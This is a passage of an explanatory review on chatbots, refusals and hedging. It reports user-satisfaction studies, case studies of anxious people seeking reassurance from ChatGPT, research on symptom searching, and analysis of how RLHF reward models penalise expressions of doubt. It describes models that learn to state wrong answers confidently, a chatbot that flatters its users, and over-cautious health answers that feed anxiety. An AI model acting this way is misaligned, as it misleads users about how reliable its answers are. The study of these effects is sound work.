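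The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write both a true and a false answer to each question. One group saw nine true and nine false answers, with no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals among the 18 responses, with or without a short explanation. The refusals read "I am unable to answer that question," and the explained ones added that the AI had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

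True answers scored about 3.8 for satisfaction, false answers about 3.0, and refusals between 1.2 and 1.9. The order was the same in every group that saw refusals. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, at about 3.1 compared with 3.9.

A score of 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so on average they half believed the false answers. Their preference therefore doesn't mean they liked answers they knew to be false. A refusal to explain what happens to swallowed gum may also have looked like a fault in the system, because most people would expect a chatbot to know.

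Explanations made refusals more acceptable to users only when there were few refusals. When two of the 18 responses were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, it raised satisfaction from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with two explained refusals, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals.

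Surprisingly, people's dislike of refusals did not carry over to the system as a whole. At the end, the five groups gave the AI similar ratings on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. But participants also didn't consider its answers more accurate when it sometimes refused. They didn't learn which answers were false until the end, so unlike the listeners in the witness experiments, they had no chance to see that caution was justified.

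### Who minds a refusal most

Before the questions, participants rated themselves on six statements about need for cognitive closure, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was almost the same for people with a low need for closure (1.96 points) and for those with a high need (1.93), although the second group might be expected to mind refusals most.

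This is evidence against a simple link between wanting closure and disliking refusals, though the rating scale may have hidden part of such a link. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, and the minimum score was 1, so people who especially disliked them had little room to rate them lower.

Need for closure did affect opinions of the whole system. People with a high need for closure rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points above those that sometimes did, while people with a low need showed no significant preference. The high-need group was also somewhat worse at separating true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points in the low-need group.

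Participants also estimated how confident the AI was in each response. Those who thought a response sounded surer tended to be more satisfied with it (average correlation 0.56). The researchers did not vary how confidently the answers were worded, so this correlation doesn't show that confidence made people satisfied. True answers also seemed to participants about 10 percentage points more confident than false ones. People may have been more satisfied with answers they believed, and assumed that the AI was sure of them too.

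### Refusals, hedges and relief

The low scores for refusals can't show how much satisfaction a chatbot would lose by hedging, because a hedge still gives the user some information. "Probably not cancer" gives the woman with the lump a vague but useful estimate of her risk, while "I am unable to answer" gives her none. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is more relevant because it tested hedges, and first-person hedges made people less keen to use the system. But they hedged half of all answers, including correct ones, and a chatbot that hedged only when it had reason to might put fewer people off.

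Hardly any of this research measures worry or relief. Kim and colleagues used medical questions, but these were not about the participants' own symptoms, and the researchers warn that people may behave differently when asking about their own. Nahar and colleagues asked whether refusals were frustrating, but an unanswered question about chewing gum can frustrate someone without worrying them. Their satisfaction scores might include some relief at getting an answer, along with interest, convenience and a belief that the answer was right.

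Researchers could separate these by asking people how worried they were before and after an answer, and changing only how sure the answer sounded. Satisfaction ratings can't replace that measurement, because the doctor who worried viewers more in the videos got about the same ratings.

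## What happens when anxious people ask a chatbot for reassurance

People caught in a cycle of reassurance seeking feel relief that soon fades, and then they ask again. Doctor's appointments end and friends get tired of hearing the same question, and these limits may help people in the cycle. A chatbot is available at any hour and shows no irritation however often they rephrase a worry.

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 31 of them, people described using AI for compulsions, mostly to get reassurance, confess or have decisions made for them. One poster had started taking worries to ChatGPT instead of friends, and suspected the friends now thought the problem had gone away. Another found ChatGPT more reassuring than Google because it went into the specifics of each fear, and found it very hard to stop.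 A third poster said reassurance from AI always ended a spiral of obsessive thoughts. Barkhuff found the posts by keyword and coded them alone, so the counts don't show how common any of this is.

A user can also reword a question until they get an answer they like, or ask it again unchanged, since the same question can get different answers. The invented model calls the woman's lump harmless in six attempts out of ten and cancer in the other four. If she asked it in three separate chats, she would have a 94% chance of getting at least one "harmless" and a 72% chance of getting answers that contradict each other. She might stop at the first comforting answer, although it would be no better supported than the others, or the contradiction might lead her to ask a fourth time.

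*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user's wording sounded anxious. If this holds for ordinary chats, chatbots tell frightened people the odds less often than they tell calm people.

### Three years of panic attacks

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) gives the most detailed record of one anxious person's chatbot use. It is an autoethnography, a study in which a researcher analyses his own experience. Pan has panic disorder, which involves recurrent attacks of intense fear, often with a racing heart and breathlessness that can feel like a heart attack. He gathered 87 ChatGPT conversations about panic and related health worries, along with medical records, diary notes and accounts from people close to him. From these he reconstructed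 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms between July 2023 and June 2026, and he had used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

Pan then classified 792 of ChatGPT's replies by the kind of help they offered. In 636 of them, one of five roles predominated.

| Role | What the reply mainly did | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Offered a possible cause for a symptom | 207 |
| Safety checker | Checked whether he needed outside help | 155 |
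| Reassurance provider | Tried to ease immediate fear | 114 |
| Interrupter of compulsive self-checking | Urged him to stop measuring or seeking confirmation | 97 |
| Action guide | Suggested something to do, such as slowing his breathing | 63 |

The other 156 replies mixed several roles, dealt with something else or made too little sense to classify. Simple reassurance was the main role in only about 18% of the classified replies, and nearly as many were attempts to interrupt his checking. Explanations can also reassure, so he was getting more comfort than the table shows.

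The main role of ChatGPT's replies often changed within a conversation. It went from safety checking to reassurance 27 times but from reassurance to safety checking only three times, perhaps because ChatGPT asked about warning signs first and offered comfort once Pan had reported none. But Pan left unclassified replies out of these counts, and long conversations contributed more changes than short ones, so the pattern may not be typical of ChatGPT.

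### More than 30 readings in half an hour

During one episode, Pan felt dizzy and measured his blood pressure at 150/90, which reminded him of an earlier frightening reading. He told ChatGPT he was afraid to move in case he suddenly died. ChatGPT reassured him only as far as the reading justified, saying that it was raised but was not by itself an emergency, and asked about the dizziness and any warning signs.

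Pan answered that he was a little breathless. He had also measured again and got nearly 160, and he asked whether a blood vessel could burst. ChatGPT then advised him not to check again just to see the number fall, unless he had new warning signs. It said he was starting to use the monitor to confirm that he was safe.

Pan checked again anyway, and after half an hour he reported that the reading was "finally" 125/79. ChatGPT pointed to the word "finally" and replied that he had treated a normal number as permission to calm down, and that he should stop there without confirming it. Pan then disclosed that he had taken more than 30 readings in that half hour and asked whether this was compulsive. ChatGPT answered that it resembled reassurance seeking driven by anxiety. It told him to stop measuring, to follow his doctor's advice about when to measure in future, and to get urgent care if warning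 symptoms were new, persistent or worsening.

The conversation excerpt ends there. Pan's notes show that he eventually felt better without medication, but not whether he put the monitor away. His relief at the normal reading came before the firm request to stop, so the request can't have caused it.

A relative in the room would have noticed Pan taking readings long before the thirtieth, but ChatGPT had only what he chose to type. At other times, when he kept checking his heart rate, his friends or family had encouraged him to take off his watch.

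### Lasting help and new things to check

Some of ChatGPT's explanations seem to have helped for a long time. In another episode, Pan's heart was racing and his hands and feet went numb, and he feared first a heart attack and then a stroke. ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing lowers carbon dioxide in the blood, which can cause tingling on both sides of the body. Pan was calmer when he later felt similar numbness, and he doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. This fits the evidence from medical consultations that an explanation can help more than general comfort. But in the same conversation ChatGPT also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which Pan and colleagues note is unsafe.

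What he had learned could also make an unfamiliar symptom more frightening. By June 2025 he associated panic with high blood pressure, so when he woke dizzy and got a reading of about 90/40, it didn't match what he expected from panic. Friends or family could not calm him, and he called emergency services.

Other replies gave him new reasons to check. After one attack, he told ChatGPT he had taken a prescribed sedative, and it listed serious reactions and warning signs. His original fear had begun to ease, but now he worried about the medicine and had more symptoms to watch for. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that over-cautious health answers can feed health anxiety.

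In January 2026, ChatGPT told Pan he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if it stayed within certain limits for the next 48 to 72 hours and no warning symptoms appeared. He then asked whether it was stable now. ChatGPT said it was and gave him another set of criteria for judging this. The warning about the sedative and the confident answer that his blood pressure was stable differed in tone, but both gave him something else to check.

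Over the three years, Pan's full panic attacks became much less frequent. He phoned friends and family less during attacks, and felt less caught in a cycle of frightening searches than when he relied on search engines. But he also saw a counsellor every month and took medication for much of the period, so the improvement can't be credited to ChatGPT.

The study has other serious limits. Pan alone coded and translated the conversations, and his co-authors did not inspect them. He is an unusual patient because he researches human-computer interaction and has monitoring devices and good access to care. Some of the evidence is his later recollection, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's underlying models during the three years. The record is valuable mainly because it covers what happened to him after the chat ended, when he would already have given any satisfaction rating.

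### "Are you just saying that?"

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a patient in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey began using ChatGPT for work emails in 2024. She later asked it what a romantic partner meant by a message, whether graduate schools would accept her, and whether she and a former boyfriend would get back together. She consulted it several times a day when her life was uncertain, but could otherwise go days without it.

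Much of Hailey's reassurance-seeking involved rewording emails many times and asking ChatGPT "How about now?" after each change. She knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so she told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked, "Are you just saying that?" She found replies more credible when they began with a warning that they would be hard to read, but she kept asking for confirmation.

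Hailey apparently wanted to be sure that the answer was true as well as soothing. A firm tone couldn't reassure her of that because she suspected ChatGPT of trying to please her. Patients have a similar problem when they think a doctor is being tactful. The stern opening was poor evidence of honesty, since a chatbot can open sternly whether or not the rest of the reply is sound.

Hailey told her therapist that using ChatGPT made her feel more confident in the short term but less confident in her own judgment over time. She also said that asking it to predict the outcome of her applications upset her, yet she found it hard to stop. Armstrong's interpretation is that ChatGPT's constant availability reinforced her anxiety. However, Hailey had often sought reassurance from other people before she used AI, and Armstrong used no standard measures and does not claim to have established a cause.

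### A theory about interrupted learning

One argument against quick reassurance, even when it is accurate, is that it keeps people from learning to live with doubt. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, apply this idea to chatbots in a theory based on how psychologists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure and response prevention, patients face what they fear without performing the ritual that usually relieves them. Someone who fears having left the door unlocked might walk away without checking. They may then learn that nothing bad happens and that they can bear the doubt. If a chatbot reassures them within seconds, the doubt ends before they can learn either.

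Zaboski and colleagues call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning needs "therapeutic friction". A source of reassurance leaves less friction when it answers quickly, settles the doubt fully, addresses the particular fear, takes little effort to consult and will answer again. Relatives hesitate, give vague replies and eventually refuse. In their theory, chatbots remove friction because they sound surer, answer at once and can produce new versions of an answer indefinitely. Chatbots may also accept the premise of a frightened question, for instance by listing remote ways to catch HIV from a door handle, and so confirm the fear that treatment is meant to disprove.

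By this reasoning, as Zaboski and colleagues point out, a chatbot that hedges should do less harm because it leaves some doubt. But they also cite research showing that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder ask more insistently when an answer doesn't feel certain enough. A hedge could therefore make asking less rewarding and still lead the person to ask more questions.

All of this is theory, and the paper contains no new data. Zaboski and colleagues say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. They also expect most patients who use AI to use it for ordinary purposes, without this problem.

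### Searching the web for symptoms

There is more evidence about earlier technology. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on how people feel after looking up symptoms online. In one survey, 71.2% of people with low health anxiety said searching left their anxiety unchanged or reduced it, compared with 32.8% of those with high health anxiety. In another, people who searched more often reported more anxiety from searching, but only if they were highly intolerant of uncertainty.

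People with high and low health anxiety may differ partly in where their searches lead. Singh and Brown studied searches that escalated from a common explanation to a serious illness, such as from dehydration to cancer as the cause of a headache. Among people with high health anxiety, 55.3% of these escalations increased anxiety and 17.0% reduced it. The proportions were similar among people with low health anxiety, but the highly anxious were more likely to escalate.

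Interviewees in the review stopped searching when they found a harmless explanation or cleared up their uncertainty, and searched again when the results were inconclusive, conflicting or alarming. This is a reason to doubt that a hedged answer will calm an anxious person in the short term. But sounding authoritative also carries a risk, because a chatbot that inspires trust could make bad news more frightening as well as good news more comforting. In a study where people read about an invented bacterial disease, health-anxious readers reacted with more worry only if they judged the information trustworthy.

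Surveys can't show whether searching causes anxiety, because people may search when they are already getting worried. *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?* reports an experiment that avoided this problem. The researchers had 147 people, nearly all students, breathe rapidly to bring on bodily symptoms, then randomly assigned them to search Google for the cause, use a medical app to diagnose the symptoms, or wait. Those who used Google or the app had more negative feelings and health anxiety afterward, and felt a stronger need to see a doctor, than those who waited.

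Everyday experience of looking up symptoms is more mixed. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* reports a survey of 515 Microsoft employees. In it, 38.5% said online health information had at some point made them anxious, while 50.3% said looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. Among patients waiting to see a stomach and bowel specialist, 21% of those who had searched felt more anxious afterwards and 2% felt less anxious. But this group may leave out people who felt calmer after searching and so never made an appointment.

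Symptom checkers, which ask about symptoms and suggest possible causes, seem to attract anxious users. More than half of the users surveyed in *Only the anxious ones?* scored above a cut-off for clinically relevant health anxiety. In *Use of Web-Based Health Services*, people rated online diagnosis systems low for easing anxiety, and online contact with experts higher. Ratings were broadly similar for people with and without symptoms of hypochondria, so not every study shows a difference between people with high and low health anxiety.

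These results may not carry over to chatbots. A search for "headache" returns links, some of them about tumours, while a chatbot can put the likely causes first and say how rare the others are. In interviews for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, participants prone to health anxiety often said that AI had calmed them, whereas web searches had made them fear the worst. These were their own impressions, though, and the most health-anxious patients in the gastroscopy study also felt better at first. Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* that there is not yet direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria, a pattern of excessive, distressing searching.

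### Anxiety and dependence on chatbots

Some researchers have instead asked whether anxious people depend more on chatbots. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, surveyed 200 students in Paraguay with an eight-item questionnaire covering excessive trust in chatbots, compulsive use and difficulty managing without them. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored slightly higher on it, but the link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal and academic background.

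Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Anxious students might turn to chatbots more often, heavy use might make students more anxious, or exams might increase both. Chatbots can also reduce anxiety when people use them as a planned form of help. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that anxiety fell by 0.37 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, although results varied widely. Those trials tested chatbots as support for mental health or healthy behaviour, which differs from repeatedly asking a chatbot about the same lump.

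### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary how hedged a chatbot's answers are and measure anxious users' distress both immediately and later. Zaboski and colleagues propose part of such an experiment, which would randomly vary whether reassurance is hedged or unhedged, tailored or generic, and immediate or delayed, and whether people can keep generating new answers. Everyone would receive the reassurance through the same channel, to separate the effects of the answer's properties from the effect of knowing that it came from a machine.

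The timing of the measurements could reverse the result. Suppose health-anxious people rate their worry at 8 out of 10 before asking about a symptom. A confident answer might immediately bring it down to 3, but it might be back at 8 by the next morning. A hedged answer with the same facts might bring it down only to 5, but it might stay there. Researchers who measured worry only at the end of the chat would recommend the confident answer, while those who waited a day would recommend the hedged one. But people given the hedged answer might just as well ask six more times that night and sleep no better, so the experiment should also count repeated questions.

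Existing studies don't show whether relief lasts longer when the reassurance is more qualified. Every patient in the gastroscopy study heard firm reassurance, so there was no qualified message to compare it with. The study of doctors' videos varied how much doubt the doctors expressed, but viewers rated their worry only right after watching.

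## How preference training penalises expressions of doubt

When developers train a chatbot, they ask people to judge an answer as soon as they have read it, before any relief it gave them can fade. The model learns from these judgments, so if people mark answers down even slightly for sounding unsure, it can learn to leave the doubt out.

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and at this stage developers call it a base model. They usually then train it on example conversations, so that it answers a question instead of just continuing the text. Preference training comes next. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

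1. People compare two or more answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The records of their choices are called preference data.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes in a question and an answer and produces a single score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer.
3. The chatbot's model writes many answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

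People take part only in the first step. In the third, the reward model rates the answers, because there are too many for people to rate. Any preference it learned from their comparisons then affects answers that no person has rated.

The comparisons also don't record why people preferred an answer, so a choice made for relief looks the same as one made for clarity. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) warns that reward models trained on such labels can reproduce raters' undesirable tendencies without making clear what drives them.

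### The formula behind the scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

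During training, an algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is −ln P(chosen over rejected). The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of being preferred, and 2.30 if it gave that answer a 10% chance.

### How a 60% preference becomes a habit

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains a hedge, and they choose the plain one 60% of the time. The formula fits their choices when the gap in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

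gap = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

This is a mild preference, since raters chose the hedged answer four times in ten. Its effect on the chatbot depends on how tightly the training ties the new model to the starting one. Developers usually include a penalty for drifting away, because a model that pursues the score freely may find odd answers that the reward model overrates. The training then maximises the average reward minus β times the drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution to this problem. The new probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / β). For two answers, this means:

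new odds = starting odds × exp(gap / β)

With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.405 / 0.1), which equals 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began with even odds would give about 58 plain answers for every hedged one. It would leave out the hedge more than 98% of the time, although raters had chosen the hedged answer 40% of the time.

With β at 1, the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the model would hedge 40% of the time, matching the raters' preference. A weaker penalty exaggerates that preference because training maximises the score rather than reproducing the mix of opinions behind it. Even a 52% preference would give odds of about 2.2 to 1 when β is 0.1. A very cautious starting model offers little protection. If it hedged nine answers in ten, it would end up hedging about one in seven.

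Real training is more complicated than this example. Answers differ in content as well as wording, so a hedged answer with a better explanation can still score higher. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the theoretical solution. Reward models also score answers on different scales, so a β of 0.1 may be strict in one system and lax in another. Still, the example shows that a chatbot can avoid hedges almost entirely even if people don't strongly dislike them.

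### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied how tone affects people's ratings. They had AI models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the style with hidden instructions, such as asking for an authoritative and persuasive response or a cautious and uncertain one. A group of online workers rated the quality of each text from 1 to 5. A second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the texts were.

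Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause is unclear, because assertive texts may be better or good texts may seem more assertive. The cautious instruction also told the models to write "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", which probably made the texts worse in other ways. The same instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The tasks also gave the models little reason to hedge, since a product description is supposed to sound confident.

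The researchers checked some of the texts themselves and found that the workers had missed many factual errors, more of them in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The workers also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters may therefore penalise a cautious answer for mistakes it doesn't contain.

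In another experiment with 900 texts, refusals reduced the overall quality rating most, and factual errors reduced it much less. Similarly, Nahar and colleagues later found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. If factual errors hardly affect ratings, a model gains little by warning that its answer may be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that preference training makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other companies' models with the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

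### Plain statements score highest

People could prefer assertive answers because they reward emphasis or because they penalise doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, separated the two by testing plain statements, intensifiers and hedges. They used a public reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant to score answers to questions about capital cities. Each answer was only an opening, such as "I think it's", and did not name a city.

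| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Intensifier | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

The reward model scored plain statements highest. Statements with an intensifier scored 3.21 points lower, and statements with a hedge scored 5.89 points lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means that people would choose the plain statement over the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

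The raters whose choices trained the reward model were far less one-sided. Zhou and colleagues examined its four training datasets, which include comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Intensifiers were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), although the researchers had expected the opposite. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than intensified ones. The researchers concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

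If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the matching score gap would be only 0.18. The test itself may account for part of the difference between 0.18 and 5.89, because a bare "I think it's" is unlike a normal answer and may produce erratic scores. Raters may also have rejected some hedged texts for reasons other than the hedging. Writers tend to hedge when they know less, so those texts may have been worse, and a reward model could learn to give hedged texts lower scores even if no rater minded the hedges.

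Penalising doubt, unlike rewarding emphasis, would push a chatbot towards telling the woman with the lump "This is not cancer" without particularly pushing it to add "definitely". The plain answer is hardly safer than the emphatic one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capitals and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on both plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones.

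### What models wrote before and after RLHF

Zhou and colleagues also gave 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all now long out of date. When the prompts didn't mention certainty, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge, an intensifier or anything in between. When the prompts asked for reasoning or a statement of certainty, 20% of answers contained intensifiers and 14% contained hedges. The intensified answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but almost half of the answers the models presented as certain were wrong.

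To find when in training this pattern arose, the researchers compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages. The versions without RLHF used more hedges than intensifiers, and the opposite was true of those with RLHF.

This seems to conflict with the low score for intensifiers. A likely explanation is that the model can answer an ordinary question without an intensifier or an expression of doubt, but a prompt asking for a statement of certainty requires one or the other, and the intensifier scores higher.

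### Overconfidence has a lasting cost

In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues had people answer 50 trivia questions with help from an AI agent named Marvin. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and learned the result after each question. Three groups of 25 saw different patterns of wording. In two of them, five of Marvin's first 20 answers had misleading wording, and the remaining 30 had none.

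| Marvin's misleading answers | Good decisions in the first 20 rounds | Good decisions in the last 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with intensifiers | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The third group saw no misleading wording and made good decisions 97% of the time. Excessive doubt harmed people's decisions more than overconfidence did at first, but they recovered once the hedges became accurate. People who had seen overconfident answers from Marvin did not fully recover. They also began to rely a little more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong, perhaps because Marvin's wording no longer seemed to mean much.

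The groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. Still, a developer who treats a missing hedge and an unnecessary one as equally bad may underestimate the harm of the missing one. People in this game also got immediate feedback, which the woman with the lump would not get.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Models can also express confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a standard set of answer pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. They added "Confidence:" and a random score to the end of each answer. High-confidence scores ranged from 7 to 10, and low-confidence scores from 0 to 3.

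When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse of two answers high confidence and the better one low confidence, the reward models chose the worse one much more often than they had without the scores.

Leng and colleagues also compared two models before and after preference training. On a set of common-sense questions, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores before this training and mostly high scores after it. The researchers then changed the reward models and the way rewards were calculated to favour better-calibrated confidence, as a later section describes.

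These tests compared answers with high confidence scores to answers with low ones, but never compared either to answers with no score, so they can't show whether reward models reward a 9 or penalise a 2. A person would also have reason to hesitate over a good answer if its author rated it 2 out of 10.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

More recent preference data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024. For each of 40 traits, such as politeness or confidence, an AI judge decided which answer in a pair showed more of it, and the researchers checked whether people had voted for that answer.

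Their measure, which they call strength, combines two things:

strength = relevance × (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference in the trait. Agreement is how often the answer with more of the trait won. Strength is positive if people tended to vote for the trait and negative if they tended to vote against it.

The strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11). Confident statements scored 0.10. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, about the same as refusing to answer. These values look small partly because many pairs didn't differ in the trait. Reversing the formula shows how often each kind of answer won when the pair did differ. The same calculation is possible with the researchers' figures for two other datasets, MultiPref, which contains ratings by experts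 and non-experts, and PRISM, which focuses on controversial and value-laden topics.

| Dataset | More confident answer won | Answer admitting more doubt won |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 61.5% | 41% |
| MultiPref | 64.5% | 53% |
| PRISM | 61% | 48% |

The Arena results are close to the 60% in the invented example, so a preference of that size is realistic. Raters in the other two datasets also favoured confident answers, but they penalised admissions of doubt hardly at all. This weakens the view that people mainly penalise doubt. But it doesn't show that they like emphasis, because an answer can seem more confident just by having fewer hedges. "Acknowledges own limitations" may also cover useful remarks, such as a warning that the model can't open a link.

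Judging confidence is also difficult. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs of answers by hand, and where both saw a difference in confidence, they agreed on which answer was more confident only 67% of the time. AI judges can disagree too: in a separate comparison of models, one judge rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat less confident than the older GPT-4o (−0.12), while another rated it considerably more confident (0.44).

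The AI judge also often rated the more confident answer as the more factually correct one, so voters may have chosen it because it seemed right. Findeis and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and don't show what voters were trying to reward.

### When a wrong answer beats a hedged right one

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided these problems by changing only the hedge. They tested four recent reward models, all among the best available, and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The questions had known answers and covered mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge. Each answer began either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

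A reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers as follows:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A hedge improves a wrong answer by warning the reader, but all five reward models generally scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged one. The best-ranked model, from the developer Skywork, favoured the hedged version on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and no more than 10% of any other set. In the one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on questions with especially plausible wrong options.

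The reward models also penalised hedging in right answers. Their accuracy, measured as how often they scored a right answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer contained the hedge. On the mathematics questions, the best-ranked model scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so training a chatbot on its scores would usually have taught it to prefer the direct wrong answer.

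The models penalised hedging whether or not they could identify the right answer. On the academic questions, the best-ranked model favoured the direct version of the right answer over the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had identified that answer correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it had not.

Differences in answer quality are unlikely to explain the penalty on hedging in these results, since the two versions contained the same answer. Fein and colleagues did not test intensifiers, so the evidence that reward models give no bonus for emphasis comes mainly from Zhou and colleagues. *BiasReducer* (2026) still includes hedging in a list of reward-model biases, describing it as a preference about cautious language that is independent of the answer's quality.

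### Removing one direction inside the model

Before a reward model calculates a score, it turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Fein and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that marks hedging, and removed it:

1. They gave the reward model pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge, and recorded the activations just before the score.
2. They averaged the activations for the hedged answers and for the direct ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, this difference gave them a "hedging direction", p.
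3. For each new answer, they removed the part of its activations, h, that lay along this direction. The reward model then calculated the score from what was left.

In symbols, the third step is:

new h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activations h extend along the hedging direction p. If there were only two activations, with p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 5), the product would be 3, and removing that component from h would leave (0, 5). The score could then no longer use the information in the first activation. Developers can do this without retraining the reward model.

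The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the right answer was hedged. A negative number means hedging slightly improved accuracy.

| Reward model | Loss before the repair | Loss after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, the older model | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, smallest model | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen-based model | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 22.6 | 0.5 |
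| Skywork, best-ranked model | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The older model lost the least accuracy, but on some tests it did no better than guessing even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose. Its smaller loss therefore doesn't show that the problem has grown in newer models.

The repair removed nearly all of the penalty and left the reward models' average accuracy on a general benchmark unchanged at 70.1%. The preference for hedged answers also began to depend more on whether the model could identify the right answer. On the academic questions, the best-ranked model now favoured the direct version of the right answer 65.4% of the time when it had identified that answer, and 33.7% when it had not.

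But 65.4% is far below the original 99.7%, so the repaired model also rewarded directness less consistently where it was justified. When both versions of an answer were wrong, it favoured the hedged one only 47.1% of the time on the same questions. The repair therefore did more to remove the general preference for direct wording than to train the model to favour hedging when an answer was wrong.

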